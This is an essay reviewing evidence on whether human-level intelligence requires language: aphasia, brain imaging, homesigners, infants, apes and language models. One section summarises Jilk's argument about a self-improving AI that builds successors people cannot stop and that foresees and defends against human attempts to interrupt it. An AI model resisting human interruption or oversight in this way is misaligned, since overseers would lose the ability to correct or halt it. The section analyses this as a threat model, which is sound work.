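Fedorenko and colleagues had already argued more generally that language is not necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested, though they allow that a task requiring it may still be found. They cite people with severe aphasia who can do mathematics, plan, reason about causes, work out what someone else believes and find their way around. They also cite brain scans showing that the language network is nearly inactive while people do arithmetic, hold things in memory, read computer code or think about other people's minds.

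They also argue that language is not sufficient for thought, since people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome often have an intellectual disability but near-typical language. This does not count against the claim that language is necessary for thought.

The tests also cover only part of human-level intelligence. Each number puzzle takes minutes, whereas designing a bridge takes months, and Daniel Dennett conjectured that long trains of thought in particular need words to keep them from wandering. Some everyday evidence on this comes from Michalowski, who notes that people with aphasia may go on playing chess and managing their family's finances. Managing money takes planning over months, though it relies on skills and written records that most of these people acquired when they could still talk.

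Mole and colleagues provide further evidence that reasoning depends on areas outside the language network. They tested 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage at number analogies and at recognizing when a question has no answer, such as whether Diane is smarter than Heather when all we know is that Sarah is smarter than both. The language network lies mostly on the left. But patients with left-sided damage named things and understood grammar about as well as the other patients, so their results provide little evidence about reasoning after a severe loss of language.

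### Patients who reason badly

Many people with aphasia do poorly on reasoning tests, even tests that require no speech. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people with and without aphasia after strokes in the left half of the brain. In one test, 60 patients arranged pictures into a story. Those with aphasia earned 35% of the points on average, and the others earned 61%. In a second test, which takes less reasoning, patients pointed to what was missing from a picture. Those with aphasia averaged 49% and the others 69%, but this difference was not reliable after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size. Baldo and colleagues took the contrast between the tests as a sign that aphasia is associated with trouble in reasoning specifically.

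That contrast is weaker than it looks. The groups differed by 26 points on one test and 20 on the other. More patients with aphasia scored in the clearly impaired range on the missing-part test (19%) than on the story test (14%). Their lesions were also, on average, more than four times as large as the other group's, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that difference.

A card-sorting test produced stronger evidence. The 81 patients had to work out an unstated sorting rule, such as matching by color, after hearing only "correct" or "incorrect" for each card. The rule then changed without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of six rules, compared with 4.4 for the other patients. Scores correlated with how well patients understood speech, but not with how fluently they spoke or how well they named things. The seven patients with the worst comprehension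 each completed at most one rule. Most of them had Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense and comprehension is poor.

The same team had earlier found a similar pattern in 107 patients with left-sided strokes. The review *Inner Speech* reports that patients with aphasia did worse on matrix puzzles, especially those that required comparing relations instead of matching shapes. Poor scores on the relational puzzles were associated with damage to areas of the left temporal lobe.

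Baldo and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from disrupted inner speech, the silent talking that helps people keep track of a problem. They cite the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who described a "dramatic silence" in her head after a stroke. She could think in pictures but found it harder to work through problems.

Baldo and colleagues also explain why other researchers find patients who reason well. Most of those patients are agrammatic, meaning that they have lost grammar but still understand many single words, and they may still be able to talk to themselves. Baldo and colleagues, who also found that many agrammatic patients did well, consider patients with Wernicke's aphasia a better test of whether reasoning requires language.

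The success of S.A. and G.S., whom Kean and colleagues classify as severely agrammatic, shows that reasoning can survive without grammar, but the men may still have used words to reason. Words alone would have been of limited use, however. To represent a rule that copies the last number to the front, a person has to combine "copy", "last" and "front" in the right way, as grammar does in a sentence. If the men had no grammar, something else must have combined the parts. Fedorenko and colleagues add that some patients who reason well have severe impairments in both words and grammar.

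Kean and colleagues respond to the group results by arguing that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke often damages both. They are right that an average over many patients can't separate these effects, and so can't prove that reasoning depends on language. The effects can be separated in a patient who has lost language but still reasons well. One of Baldo's own patients, who had Wernicke's aphasia, scored 70% on the picture stories. Baldo's team classed this as moderately impaired, but it was above the average for patients without aphasia.

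The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest about whether reasoning requires language. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports reasoning but is not essential to it. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help by storing partial results, as digits and diagrams do. That help may vary with culture. Baldo and colleagues report research in which inner speech helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but disrupted some tasks for East Asian Americans.

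### Picture stories and the borders of language

Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kean's team. They used fMRI to scan 18 people who had used Japanese Sign Language since birth, 12 of them deaf, as the participants solved picture-only puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, participants chose the missing middle scene of a three-part story. In the others, they looked for a missing piece of a picture, a rotated object, the missing diagram in a sequence or a matching analogy.

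The team used the missing-piece puzzles as the baseline because they judged that these puzzles involved no linguistic operations. Compared with this baseline, the story puzzles activated many areas, including parts of the left frontal lobe and both temporal lobes. Some of the same areas responded more when participants watched stories in sign language than when they counted small circles that appeared over similar videos. Hino and colleagues concluded that reasoning and language share brain systems. They proposed that one system handles embedding one structure in another, and that a second handles propositions, or who did what to what.

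The teams defined the language areas differently. Kean's team located them in each person by comparing sentences with made-up words. Hino and colleagues fitted every brain to a standard template, blurred the images slightly and looked for areas that responded across the group. A group map can show language and reasoning overlapping even if they overlap in nobody's brain, because a language area may sit a little farther forward in one person than in another. Their comparison also captured more than words and grammar, because following a signed story requires keeping track of characters and events, and counting circles does not. Following a picture story also requires this, so the overlap might reflect the understanding of stories.

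The interpretation of the scans also depends on which puzzles count as linguistic. The team decided this in advance, based on linguistic theory. For example, they counted rotating an object as partly linguistic because a half turn can be made of two quarter turns. A critic could accept the scans but argue that such steps belong to thought in general and are also used in language.

Still, Kean and colleagues' logic tasks included no stories, and Baldo's and Hino's teams both found a connection between language and reasoning about picture stories. Reasoning about a sequence of events may rely on language more than reasoning about lists of digits does. Researchers could test this by locating each volunteer's language network and then giving the volunteers Hino's story puzzles.

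Some neuroscientists object to that method as well. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call it circular to define the language network by its response to language and then test whether the same areas are specific to language. They think language involves much of the brain, and that averaging over many kinds of words and sentences hides this. The charge of circularity seems overstated, because choosing areas that respond to language does not guarantee that they will be inactive during logic. Kean and colleagues add that researchers can find the same network without any language task, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. The claim that language is widely distributed is harder to answer, because if some language processing takes place outside the network, inactivity in the network does not prove that a person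 is reasoning without language. The evidence from patients matters more in that case, since it depends on what people can no longer do with language, not on where the brain processes it.

### Keeping inner speech busy

Researchers can also disrupt language in healthy people for a few minutes. In a verbal interference experiment, people do a task while repeating a syllable or a recorded passage aloud. If this hurts their performance more than a nonverbal distraction such as tapping a rhythm does, the task may draw on language.

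The best-known example is a 1999 experiment on finding one's bearings. The psychologists Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall. They turned each adult around until she was disoriented, then asked her to find the object. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, and adults normally use the wall color to choose between them. Adults who were repeating speech searched both corners about equally, as rats and toddlers do, while adults who were clapping along to a rhythm still used the color.

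The philosopher Peter Carruthers built a theory on this result in *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (2002). He proposed that the mind has specialized systems, such as one for the shape of a space, that can each work without language but cannot easily combine their information. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" joins shape and color, and he argued that people combine thoughts from different systems by forming sentences silently. If Carruthers is right, a mind without language could be clever within each domain but would lack much of the flexibility that human-level intelligence requires.

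Later evidence supports the weaker claim that language helps people reorient. Baldo and colleagues report that even researchers who doubted the original experiment found this effect, though they did not find language crucial. Another team gave a similar landmark task to five people with aphasia and concluded that language probably helps but is not critical.

Many interference experiments also have a design problem, because repeating speech may be harder than tapping. The article *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* describes an experiment in which a verbal distraction, but not a nonverbal one, made people worse at judging what someone with a false belief would do. When other researchers matched the distractions more closely for difficulty, both impaired performance about equally. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023), in *Verbal interference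 paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies that had a control task, but a control task helps only if it is as demanding as the verbal one. Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech sounds, not the network that handles words and grammar.

In an experiment by Lupyan (2009), healthy adults became worse at grouping things by a single feature, such as color, when a second task occupied their speech, but not at grouping things that belong together in a situation. Many people with aphasia show the same pattern. A visual distraction did not produce it, so the effect is harder to dismiss as mere distraction. The result suggests that words help people pick out one feature and ignore the rest. This fits Andy Clark's view that labels make some problems easier, but it does not show that those problems require words.

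### How the adult brain came to be divided

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that even if adults reason without their language areas, language may still have contributed a great deal to their ability to reason. They suggest that as people become expert at a language, specialized brain areas come to handle its sounds and grammar. A scan of an adult would then show language and reasoning in separate areas, even if words had helped that person learn to reason. Similarly, someone who learned chess from a book can play without the book, but that does not show that she would have worked out the game on her own.

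They support this with a comparison to language models. These models develop specialized circuits for grammar, such as making a verb agree with its noun, and probably use different mechanisms to diagnose a patient. Their skill at diagnosis is still not independent of language, since they learned it from text. The comparison shows that separate mechanisms can have a common origin in language, but not that human reasoning has that origin.

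Evidence about understanding other minds fits the view of Lupyan and colleagues better. They point out that people learn what others think mostly by being told. People who develop aphasia as adults show no pronounced loss of this understanding, but deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with it. We would expect this pattern if language helps build the ability but is not needed to keep it.

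None of this revives the strict reading of the necessity claim. Lupyan and colleagues say that a causal role for language does not make it the medium of thought. The abilities of S.A. and G.S. also don't count against the developmental reading, on which a mind needs language to reach the human level, because both men had talked for more than 40 years before their injuries. Kean and colleagues agree that their results leave open whether people need exposure to language to learn to reason logically.

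Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain already separates language from other thinking by about age four. But four-year-olds have had years of language in which words could have shaped their thinking. The most informative period would be from about six months to three years, when children begin to link words to meanings. Children that young are so difficult to scan that nobody yet knows how their language areas change over this period.

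## People, infants and animals without language

Unlike adults with aphasia, people who never learned a language can provide evidence on whether human-level intelligence needs language to develop. Most of those studied are deaf and grew up in hearing families that did not sign. They could not hear speech well enough to learn it, and they had no contact with a signing community. Researchers call them homesigners because they communicate with gestures they made up at home.

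Much of this research comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children came together at a center for special education in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s and created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Only a small share of deaf Nicaraguans have joined that community, so researchers can compare homesigners with deaf people from the same country who learned the language in its earliest form, and with others who learned it once it had grown richer.

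Homesigners have some language. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013), in *Communicating about quantity without a language model*, describe earlier research that found nouns, verbs, grammatical subjects, negation and questions in homesign. The four Nicaraguan adults they studied also hold jobs and have hearing friends. But each has a different system, and their relatives and friends use only part of it. A homesigner has a system with some grammar, but no inherited vocabulary and nobody else who is fluent.

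### Exact numbers

The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers above five, and the Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have none at all. Adults in both groups have trouble matching large sets of objects exactly. The lack of number words could explain this, but so could a way of life in which people rarely need to tell eight objects from nine.

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues separated these explanations by testing four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 20 to 29, who use money every day and live among people who count. All four could identify coins and bills, and three of them beat chance on every money test, including judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit bill. If living in a culture that values exact numbers were enough, they should have done well on other number tasks too. Daniel Casasanto, a language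 researcher who had been wary of earlier studies linking language to number, found the study exciting for this reason, according to KUNC's *Without Language, Large Numbers Don't Add Up* (2011).

In one task, participants held up fingers to show how many items were on a card. The homesigners were always right for one, two or three items. For larger sets they came close, but with unlimited time their first answer was exactly right on only 44% of trials. When they saw the card for a second or two, they were right 31% of the time, about the same as hearing Nicaraguans (34%), who had no time to count either. The homesigners therefore estimated about as well as the hearing participants but, unlike them, gained little from extra time.

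The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put some objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or just stirred them. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners nearly always repeated the gesture (97% of trials). When it changed, they never repeated it, and they usually held up more fingers if objects had been added and fewer if objects had been removed, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to find the new number.

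The homesigners had trouble even with matching tasks, which required no number gestures. They had to lay out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or knock back as many times as she had knocked on their fists. Across six such tasks, they were right on 33% of trials with more than three items. Hearing adults who had never gone to school scored 91%, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the homesigners' difficulty. When the chips stayed in view, the homesigners tallied them on their fingers and got 61% right. None put one chip next to each of the experimenter's chips, which would have guaranteed the right answer, and none used finger tallies for the knocks.

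In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, Flaherty and Senghas (2011) gave 11 counting and matching tasks to 30 deaf and 10 hearing participants. The researchers agreed that people need a memorized sequence of number symbols to become fully numerate, and that living in a numerate culture is not enough. But according to *Numbers and Numerosity*, Columbia University's summary of the project, some adults without such a sequence could still find the exact size of large sets in certain situations. These adults failed when items appeared one after another. One-to-one matching might explain both results, since it is easier when all the items are in view.

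The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both suggest that people without a count list can sometimes reach an exact answer, but have no method that works in every case. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, a study of an Amazonian group, also reports that Aboriginal Australian children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers did as well on some exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Aboriginal children used another method, relying on the spatial arrangement of the objects rather than on words as the Melbourne children did.

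The sequence of symbols also does not have to be part of a full language. Before the 1990s, deaf Nicaraguans who could count generally held up one finger for each item and showed twenty by signing ten twice. Flaherty and Senghas found that even an unconventional system like this was enough to track exact quantities. Some deaf adults learned to count late in life and could then do this too, though they made more mistakes than people who had learned as children. The homesigners may have lacked a counting tool, which language usually supplies but a tally or an abacus might also provide.

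### Knowing that someone else is mistaken

Understanding other people may depend more heavily on language. Psychologists often test this understanding with stories about false beliefs. In one version described in Scientific American, a boy helps put a toy under a bed and leaves the room, and another boy moves the toy. Participants choose the picture that completes the story. To answer correctly, they have to realize that the first boy will look under the bed because he still thinks the toy is there.

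Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, followed users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. The people who had created the language used fewer verbs such as "know" and "think" than the younger people who had learned it from them, and they passed false-belief tests less often despite having more life experience. Experience alone had not made up for the difference in language. Over the two years, the older signers encountered more of these verbs and their scores improved, though they were still not perfect. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between age groups because it follows changes in the same people.

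Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult homesigners with a method that needed almost no language. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those cookies were fake. A newcomer who had not seen this arrived later, and the participant earned a small payment for correctly predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox that held a key instead of matches, and participants had to predict whether the newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

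| Group | Average years of schooling | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Creators of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 10.5 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers | 0.4 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners answered as if the newcomer knew what they knew, predicting that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies and would match the matchbox with a lock. They had no trouble saying which picture the person opposite them saw when a card had a cat on one side and a cap on the other. They also knew that an instant photo of a toy duck would still show the duck after a truck had taken the duck's place. They could therefore keep track of an outdated picture, but they did not use an outdated belief to predict what someone would do.

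The samples are very small. Even if half of all homesigners could pass the cookie test, as in the other groups, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four in the study would fail. Half or more of the hearing adults also failed each test, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. Gagne and Coppola suggest that lack of schooling may be part of the reason, and that adults who spend most of their time with familiar people get little practice at this kind of prediction. But schooling alone does not explain the pattern, because the signers had about ten years of it and did no better than the unschooled speakers.

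The homesigners may also understand more than the tests showed. The experimenters could hear, and deaf people often find that hearing people know things they have missed, so the homesigners may have learned to assume that hearing people are well informed. Gagne and Coppola also point out that nobody has measured where homesigners look while they wait for a mistaken person to act, and that their gaze might show understanding missing from their explicit choices.

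*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that adult homesigners pass tests of representational change, which are about changes in a person's own view of something. If passing these tests means that homesigners recognize their own past mistakes, it counts against Davidson's view that the idea of being wrong comes from interpreting speech. Davidson could answer that homesigners interpret gestures, and that their exchanges with relatives are enough like speech to give them the idea.

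### Top, middle and bottom

Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, tested whether words also help people think about space. They studied deaf children in Istanbul whose parents had not exposed them to sign language. When five of these children described short videos, they readily gestured that a box moved to a bus, but almost never that it ended up on top of the bus.

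The researchers then gave a different task to 13 homesigning children, only two of whom had also described the videos. Each child saw two identical boxes with three shelves. The experimenter put a "winner" card on one shelf of the first box, and the child had to find the winner on the same shelf of the second. Guessing would give a score of 33%. Homesigners chose correctly 45% of the time and hearing Turkish children 74%. When the cards had patterns that could mislead the children, the scores were 42% and 54%. Homesigners were also worse at remembering which shelf the experimenter had used in the first box, so part of their difficulty came before they had to compare the boxes.

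The experimenter used no spatial words with the deaf or the hearing children. In an earlier experiment, hearing preschoolers did better when they heard "I'm putting it at the top" than when they heard "I'm putting it here." The advantage remained a few days later, when nobody used spatial words. Because the earlier experiment varied what the children heard, it provides better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of deaf and hearing children.

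Gentner and colleagues matched the two groups on a puzzle about fitting shapes together, which makes a general delay a less likely explanation, but they make no firm causal claim. Their case assumes that the children in the second study lacked gestures for "top" and "middle", which the researchers inferred from the first study instead of checking directly. Deaf children without a shared language may also miss many games and explanations that teach other children about space.

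A comparison between signers reduces some of these problems. Gentner and colleagues report that people who learned Nicaraguan Sign Language in its richer form described locations more consistently than its creators, and were better at finding a hidden location after being disoriented. Both groups belonged to a signing community, so isolation is less likely to explain the difference.

Hyde and colleagues (2011) studied a 13-year-old deaf boy who had had very little language since infancy. He could find his way using the shape of a space or using a landmark, but did very poorly when he had to combine the two, as Carruthers's theory would predict. But he was good at both exact and approximate arithmetic, including problems with number symbols. One child whose early life is mostly unknown can't settle either question, but his case shows that a lack of language does not always cause the same difficulties.

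### Ruling things out before learning to talk

Infants have had far less time than adult homesigners to find ways of doing things without language, but researchers can test them before they have much language. Many experiments with infants involve a simple inference. For example, if the keys are in the coat or the bag, and they are not in the coat, they must be in the bag. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism ("A or B, not A, so B").

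Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, used a short film to test reasoning by elimination in infants aged 12 and 19 months. Two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, appear on a stage. A screen hides them, and a cup scoops one up so that only its top shows. The infant can't tell which object is in the cup. Then the screen drops and reveals the umbrella, so the cup must hold the doll. Finally, the film reveals what is in the cup, which is either the doll or, impossibly, another umbrella.

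Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The 19-month-olds looked at the impossible ending for an average of 10.5 seconds and at the possible one for 7.7 seconds. The 12-month-olds averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. In this film the impossible ending also showed the same object twice in a row, and the repetition alone might have caught their attention. The researchers made a second version in which the *possible* ending repeated an object and the impossible one did not. Both age groups still looked longer at the impossible ending.

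The researchers also recorded the infants' eyes at the moment the inference became possible. The infants' pupils widened more when they had to work out what was in the cup than when they had seen the object go into it. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup more often (71% of trials compared with 50%). Adults who watched similar films showed the same pattern, but faster.

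This is good evidence that infants infer what is in the cup, but they may not do it by ruling anything out. In *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) propose a simpler explanation. The infant remembers that there was an umbrella and a doll. Once the umbrella appears, only the doll is unaccounted for and only the object in the cup is unidentified, so she matches the doll to the cup. She doesn't need to think "It's the umbrella or the doll" or "It's not the umbrella."

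*Core Logic* (2025) reports three experiments that are harder to explain in this way. Adults and 14-month-olds watched an agent whose preference they could infer only by ruling out physical possibilities that would have made its behavior irrational. The infants were surprised when the agent later acted against that preference, and a further experiment showed that the novelty of the scene was not the cause. If the infants were reasoning as the study concludes, they were combining what they knew about objects with what they expected of agents. Carruthers's theory implies that this is difficult without language. But 14-month-olds have heard a great deal of speech and understand some words, so they are not completely without language.

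Somewhat older children often fail tests that seem to need the same inference. Feiman and colleagues hid an object in one of two places and showed the child that one of them was empty. At 15 months, children did not reliably choose the other place. Some signs of success appeared at 17 months, and children did well by 20 months. The ages were the same in a second task, about which objects make a machine work. Neither test requires understanding the word "or", so difficulty with that word can't explain the failures. The demands of searching or choosing might explain them, since watching a film involves neither.

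A child can pass that test without grasping "or", by avoiding the empty place and trying what is left. Psychologists therefore use a harder test with four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hides one sticker in each pair and then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must then hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of holding one. Jones and Call (2025) report in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that children reliably choose the certain cup from about age three. If the experimenter instead removes a cup that held a sticker, the other cup in its pair must be empty, and children do not reliably switch to the second pair until they are five.

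The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest that these failures occur because young children imagine just one outcome and treat it as fact. If it is wrong, they imagine another. On this view, children learn to keep several possibilities in mind partly by learning words such as "might" and "must". The ages fit this theory, but memory and self-control also improve between three and five. Testing adult homesigners with the same cups would help separate the effects of language and age.

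### Apes and the four cups

Many animals can solve the two-cup problem, including apes, parrots and elephants. Jones and Call gave the harder test to 19 apes at Twycross Zoo in England, using sweet potato instead of stickers. In one version, the experimenter removed the first cup. In the other, the ape chose a cup and then chose again from the remaining three. A perfect reasoner would always stay with the same pair after an empty cup and always switch after a cup with food. An ape choosing at random would switch two-thirds of the time in both cases, since two of the three remaining cups are in the other pair.

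As a group, the apes did slightly better than this. When the experimenter removed the cup, they switched 60% of the time after an empty cup and 69% of the time after one with food. A five-year-old female orangutan did far better in the version with two choices. She switched 8% of the time after an empty cup and 90% of the time after finding food. Her results did not improve gradually, as they probably would have if she had been learning a trick. She therefore handled both forms of the inference, that at least one cup in a pair has food and that no more than one does. When the experimenter removed the cup, her rates were 50% and 81%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

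The orangutan might have been following a simple rule of switching after finding food and staying after finding nothing. Jones and Call tested this by adding trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair of cups, so that the rule gave the wrong answer. Fifteen apes took part, including the orangutan and six chimpanzees from Edinburgh Zoo that were new to the test. The apes adjusted their choices on the new trials, but the experimenter had handled only one pair of cups, which may have drawn their attention to it. On the original kind of trial, they no longer switched reliably more often after finding food than after finding an empty cup. In the new two-choice trials, the orangutan always chose a cup with food first, but she sometimes switched to the empty pair next, as the rule would predict.

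Her first results are hard to explain as luck, but they are not clear evidence of flexible logic. Jones and Call suggest that the mixed trials may have overloaded the apes' memory and attention, and that the four-cup test may be a poor measure of what apes can infer. In their earlier, easier test with two cups, a chimpanzee chose one cup, and the experimenter then showed what was in the other and offered half a piece of food in exchange for the unopened cup. The chimpanzees took this offer more often when the opened cup had held the food, which suggests they understood that food in one cup meant none in the other.

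This result also bears on Bermúdez's view that examining one's own thoughts requires sentences. A chimpanzee that gives up its first choice may be judging that its guess was probably wrong, but it could also be updating its view of where the food is without thinking about its guess. The four-cup test has the same limitation, since even a perfect score would show good reasoning about food without showing that the subject had examined its own reasoning.

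Teaching an ape symbols does not necessarily make it think more like a person. In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested Kanzi, a bonobo that had learned many symbols. People who learn to select shapes in a fixed order tend to classify an unclear shape by its place in that order, much as English speakers use word order to tell that "book" is a verb in "book a place" and a noun in "place a book". Neither Kanzi nor two macaque monkeys did this. However, Kanzi was the only bonobo to finish the training, and an animal could lack this habit and still be good at solving problems.

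### From these groups to other minds

No person or animal in these studies came close to showing the full range of human abilities without language, so the studies do not refute the claim that human-level intelligence needs language to develop. Homesigners can work, handle money, estimate quantities and tell what another person can see. They have trouble with large exact numbers, and probably with predicting what a mistaken person will do. Infants and apes can find something by ruling out other places, at least in simple cases, but the evidence that they can reason about several possibilities at once is mixed.

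The difficulties of homesigners, infants and apes do not prove the developmental reading either, because each group lacks much more than language. Homesigners have usually missed school and many conversations. Infants have immature brains and little experience. Apes have different brains from people, so an ape that had learned a human language might still forget which cups held food.

The homesigners' trouble with numbers also shows why limits on human minds may not apply to other kinds of mind. A person can take in about three or four objects at a glance. Tracking larger numbers exactly requires another method, which for most people is a list of number words. An alien whose memory automatically kept an exact tally of everything it saw would not need one, and a simple electronic counter already registers exact numbers without understanding language. These experiments don't show what else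 such an alien could learn.

The homesigners' successes are just as hard to generalize. Speakers show them how to use coins and tools, and they may also have inherited brain structures from talking ancestors, as Dennett warned. A mind with neither advantage might do worse than they do, or much better if it had other ways to remember, keep track of possibilities and learn from others' discoveries.

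## Human knowledge stored in language, and machines that learn without it

People get most of what they know from others. An engineer who designs a bridge uses calculus, tables of steel strength and lessons from past collapses, and she discovered almost none of this herself. Each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out and adds to it, which researchers call cumulative culture. S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, could find hidden rules without using grammar, but neither could have invented calculus alone.

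The practical reading of the necessity claim is that nobody will in fact reach human-level intelligence without language. It rests largely on people's use of language to store knowledge. An individual mind may be able to reason without words, but if human achievement depends on knowledge that people have gathered over thousands of years and keep mostly in language, a mind without language would lack most of that knowledge.

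People pass on some knowledge without words. In *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Browning and the AI researcher LeCun point out that apprentices learn precise movements by copying skilled workers, that people learn to prepare foods and medicines through custom, and that IKEA's assembly instructions use only drawings. A mind without language could learn many crafts from others in these ways, but it is hard to see how it could learn quantum mechanics.

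### Rediscovering science from scratch

In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) uses this dependence to make an argument about the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which an AI system designs a more intelligent successor, which designs a better one, until people can no longer stop the process. He argues that any system able to keep this going would need a "conceptual-linguistic faculty" that works much like the human one.

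This faculty combines words, which are discrete, with what Jilk calls semantic contents, the graded and overlapping impressions that experience leaves behind. The sight of a bank can call up the word "bank", and the word can call up the smell of an old marble lobby. It can also call up other words, such as "mortgage", which may remind someone to move money before her next payment. Jilk thinks a database of symbols cannot understand words because it connects them only to one another.

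His main argument has five steps:

1. Each system must be able to design a better one by itself, because people could otherwise stop the process by refusing to help.
2. Designing a better system takes a great deal of science and engineering. Faster computer chips alone require quantum mechanics and long experience with advanced materials.
3. Outside people's heads, this knowledge exists mainly in words, diagrams, tools and machines.
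4. A system without human-like concepts cannot use the words or the diagrams. It can learn little from the tools and machines either, since an object seldom shows what it is for or how people made it.
5. The system would therefore have to rediscover much of science before it could build a successor.

Jilk argues that translating human knowledge into a form that requires no language would not get around the fourth step, and gives the speed of light as an example. Suppose a machine has all the equations of physics and a thorough explanation of them. The speed of light appears in many of the equations, so the machine has to know what light is. People could show it the sun, a fire and a flash of lightning, but it would have to generalize beyond these cases. It would also have to recognize the instruments that produce and detect light, tell their parts from one another and picture how they work.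 The explanation would describe all this in more words, and the machine would have to connect each one to something in the world. It would even have to tell physics from poetry about light. A programmer could enter the value of the speed of light, but the same difficulty would come up with each new idea.

The example shows that nobody can use a physics book without concepts of the things it describes, but not that those concepts must come with words. A machine with no words might still recognize lamps, mirrors and detectors and predict what they will do, and so have much of what Jilk means by semantic contents. It couldn't read the book, so Jilk's case depends on how long the machine would take to learn the physics without it.

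Jilk thinks a machine would take very long to acquire this knowledge on its own. Humans with modern minds took about 100,000 years to reach the threshold of AI. A machine built to seek knowledge would be faster, but it would have to learn how objects move, make tools, find and refine ores, and eventually invent transistors without knowing in advance that it needed them. Practice in a simulated world would be quicker, but Jilk expects that lessons from a simplified world would transfer poorly to the real one. He admits that there might be some enormous shortcut in nature, though he sees no evidence of one. A system could also avoid having to learn physics by improving only its own software, but then it could not build itself more hardware.

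Jilk's second argument is about self-defense. To stop people from interrupting the process, a system would have to foresee their plans, including deceptions like the Allies' efforts to hide that they had broken the Enigma code in the Second World War. He thinks a system without human-like concepts would misjudge people badly.

These arguments don't establish that human-level intelligence requires language, for two reasons. First, Jilk explicitly does not claim that a machine needs language to understand the world, act in it, or even be superintelligent. People could build a brilliant machine that had no language because they would supply the scientific knowledge themselves, but the machine couldn't build its own successor without a long period of research. Second, his conclusion concerns what a mind knows more than how well it can learn. People who lived 50,000 years ago presumably learned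 about as well as people do now, yet none could have made a transistor. A machine in their position would have a human-level ability to learn but could not yet do much of what people can do today.

### What a vocabulary contains

For Jilk, language gives access to knowledge that people have stored. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a good deal of that knowledge is in the language itself. In their view, earlier speakers had to work out many of the categories that words label, rather than finding them already marked out in nature. Very few people could invent number words, for instance, though nearly everyone can learn them. Homesigners have trouble with exact numbers, which suggests that people struggle with them when they have no number words.

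Each language contains thousands of these ready-made abstractions. A child who learns the word "alibi" learns that someone who was elsewhere when a crime happened did not commit it. She could have worked out this connection between place, time and guilt herself, but she learns from the word that the connection is useful. Lupyan and colleagues describe a vocabulary as a kind of compression, because a short word replaces many particular cases and keeps what speakers have found useful about them.

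They use this idea to explain why learning to predict text enables language models to do so much. Predicting "morning" after "Good" takes only knowledge of common word pairs. But suppose the text says someone left the milk out on a hot night and poured it into her coffee the next day. Some model of what heat does to milk and how people react to sour coffee helps in predicting what comes next. A large enough network that gets good at prediction therefore learns a compressed model of the world as people describe it.

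The design of these networks gives the argument some support. Most language models are transformers, which have no machinery specific to language and can also classify images. Before training, a transformer cannot infer what a speaker means, and handling "Mary loves John" does not help it handle "John loves Mary." It learns both abilities from text. Many models also do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps in words before answering. Similarly, people learn a new category more easily when it has a name, even if the rest of their experience is the same.

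All this shows that language can teach a great deal, but not that language is the only way to learn it. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would compare networks that learned from language with networks that learned without it. They predict that machines without language could match the intelligence of animals but would struggle with analogies, reasoning about other minds, and learning the wide range of skills people acquire for reasons other than survival.

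### Three days of Go

Board games provided the first famous case of superhuman skill without language. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after training partly on records of human games. A year later, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

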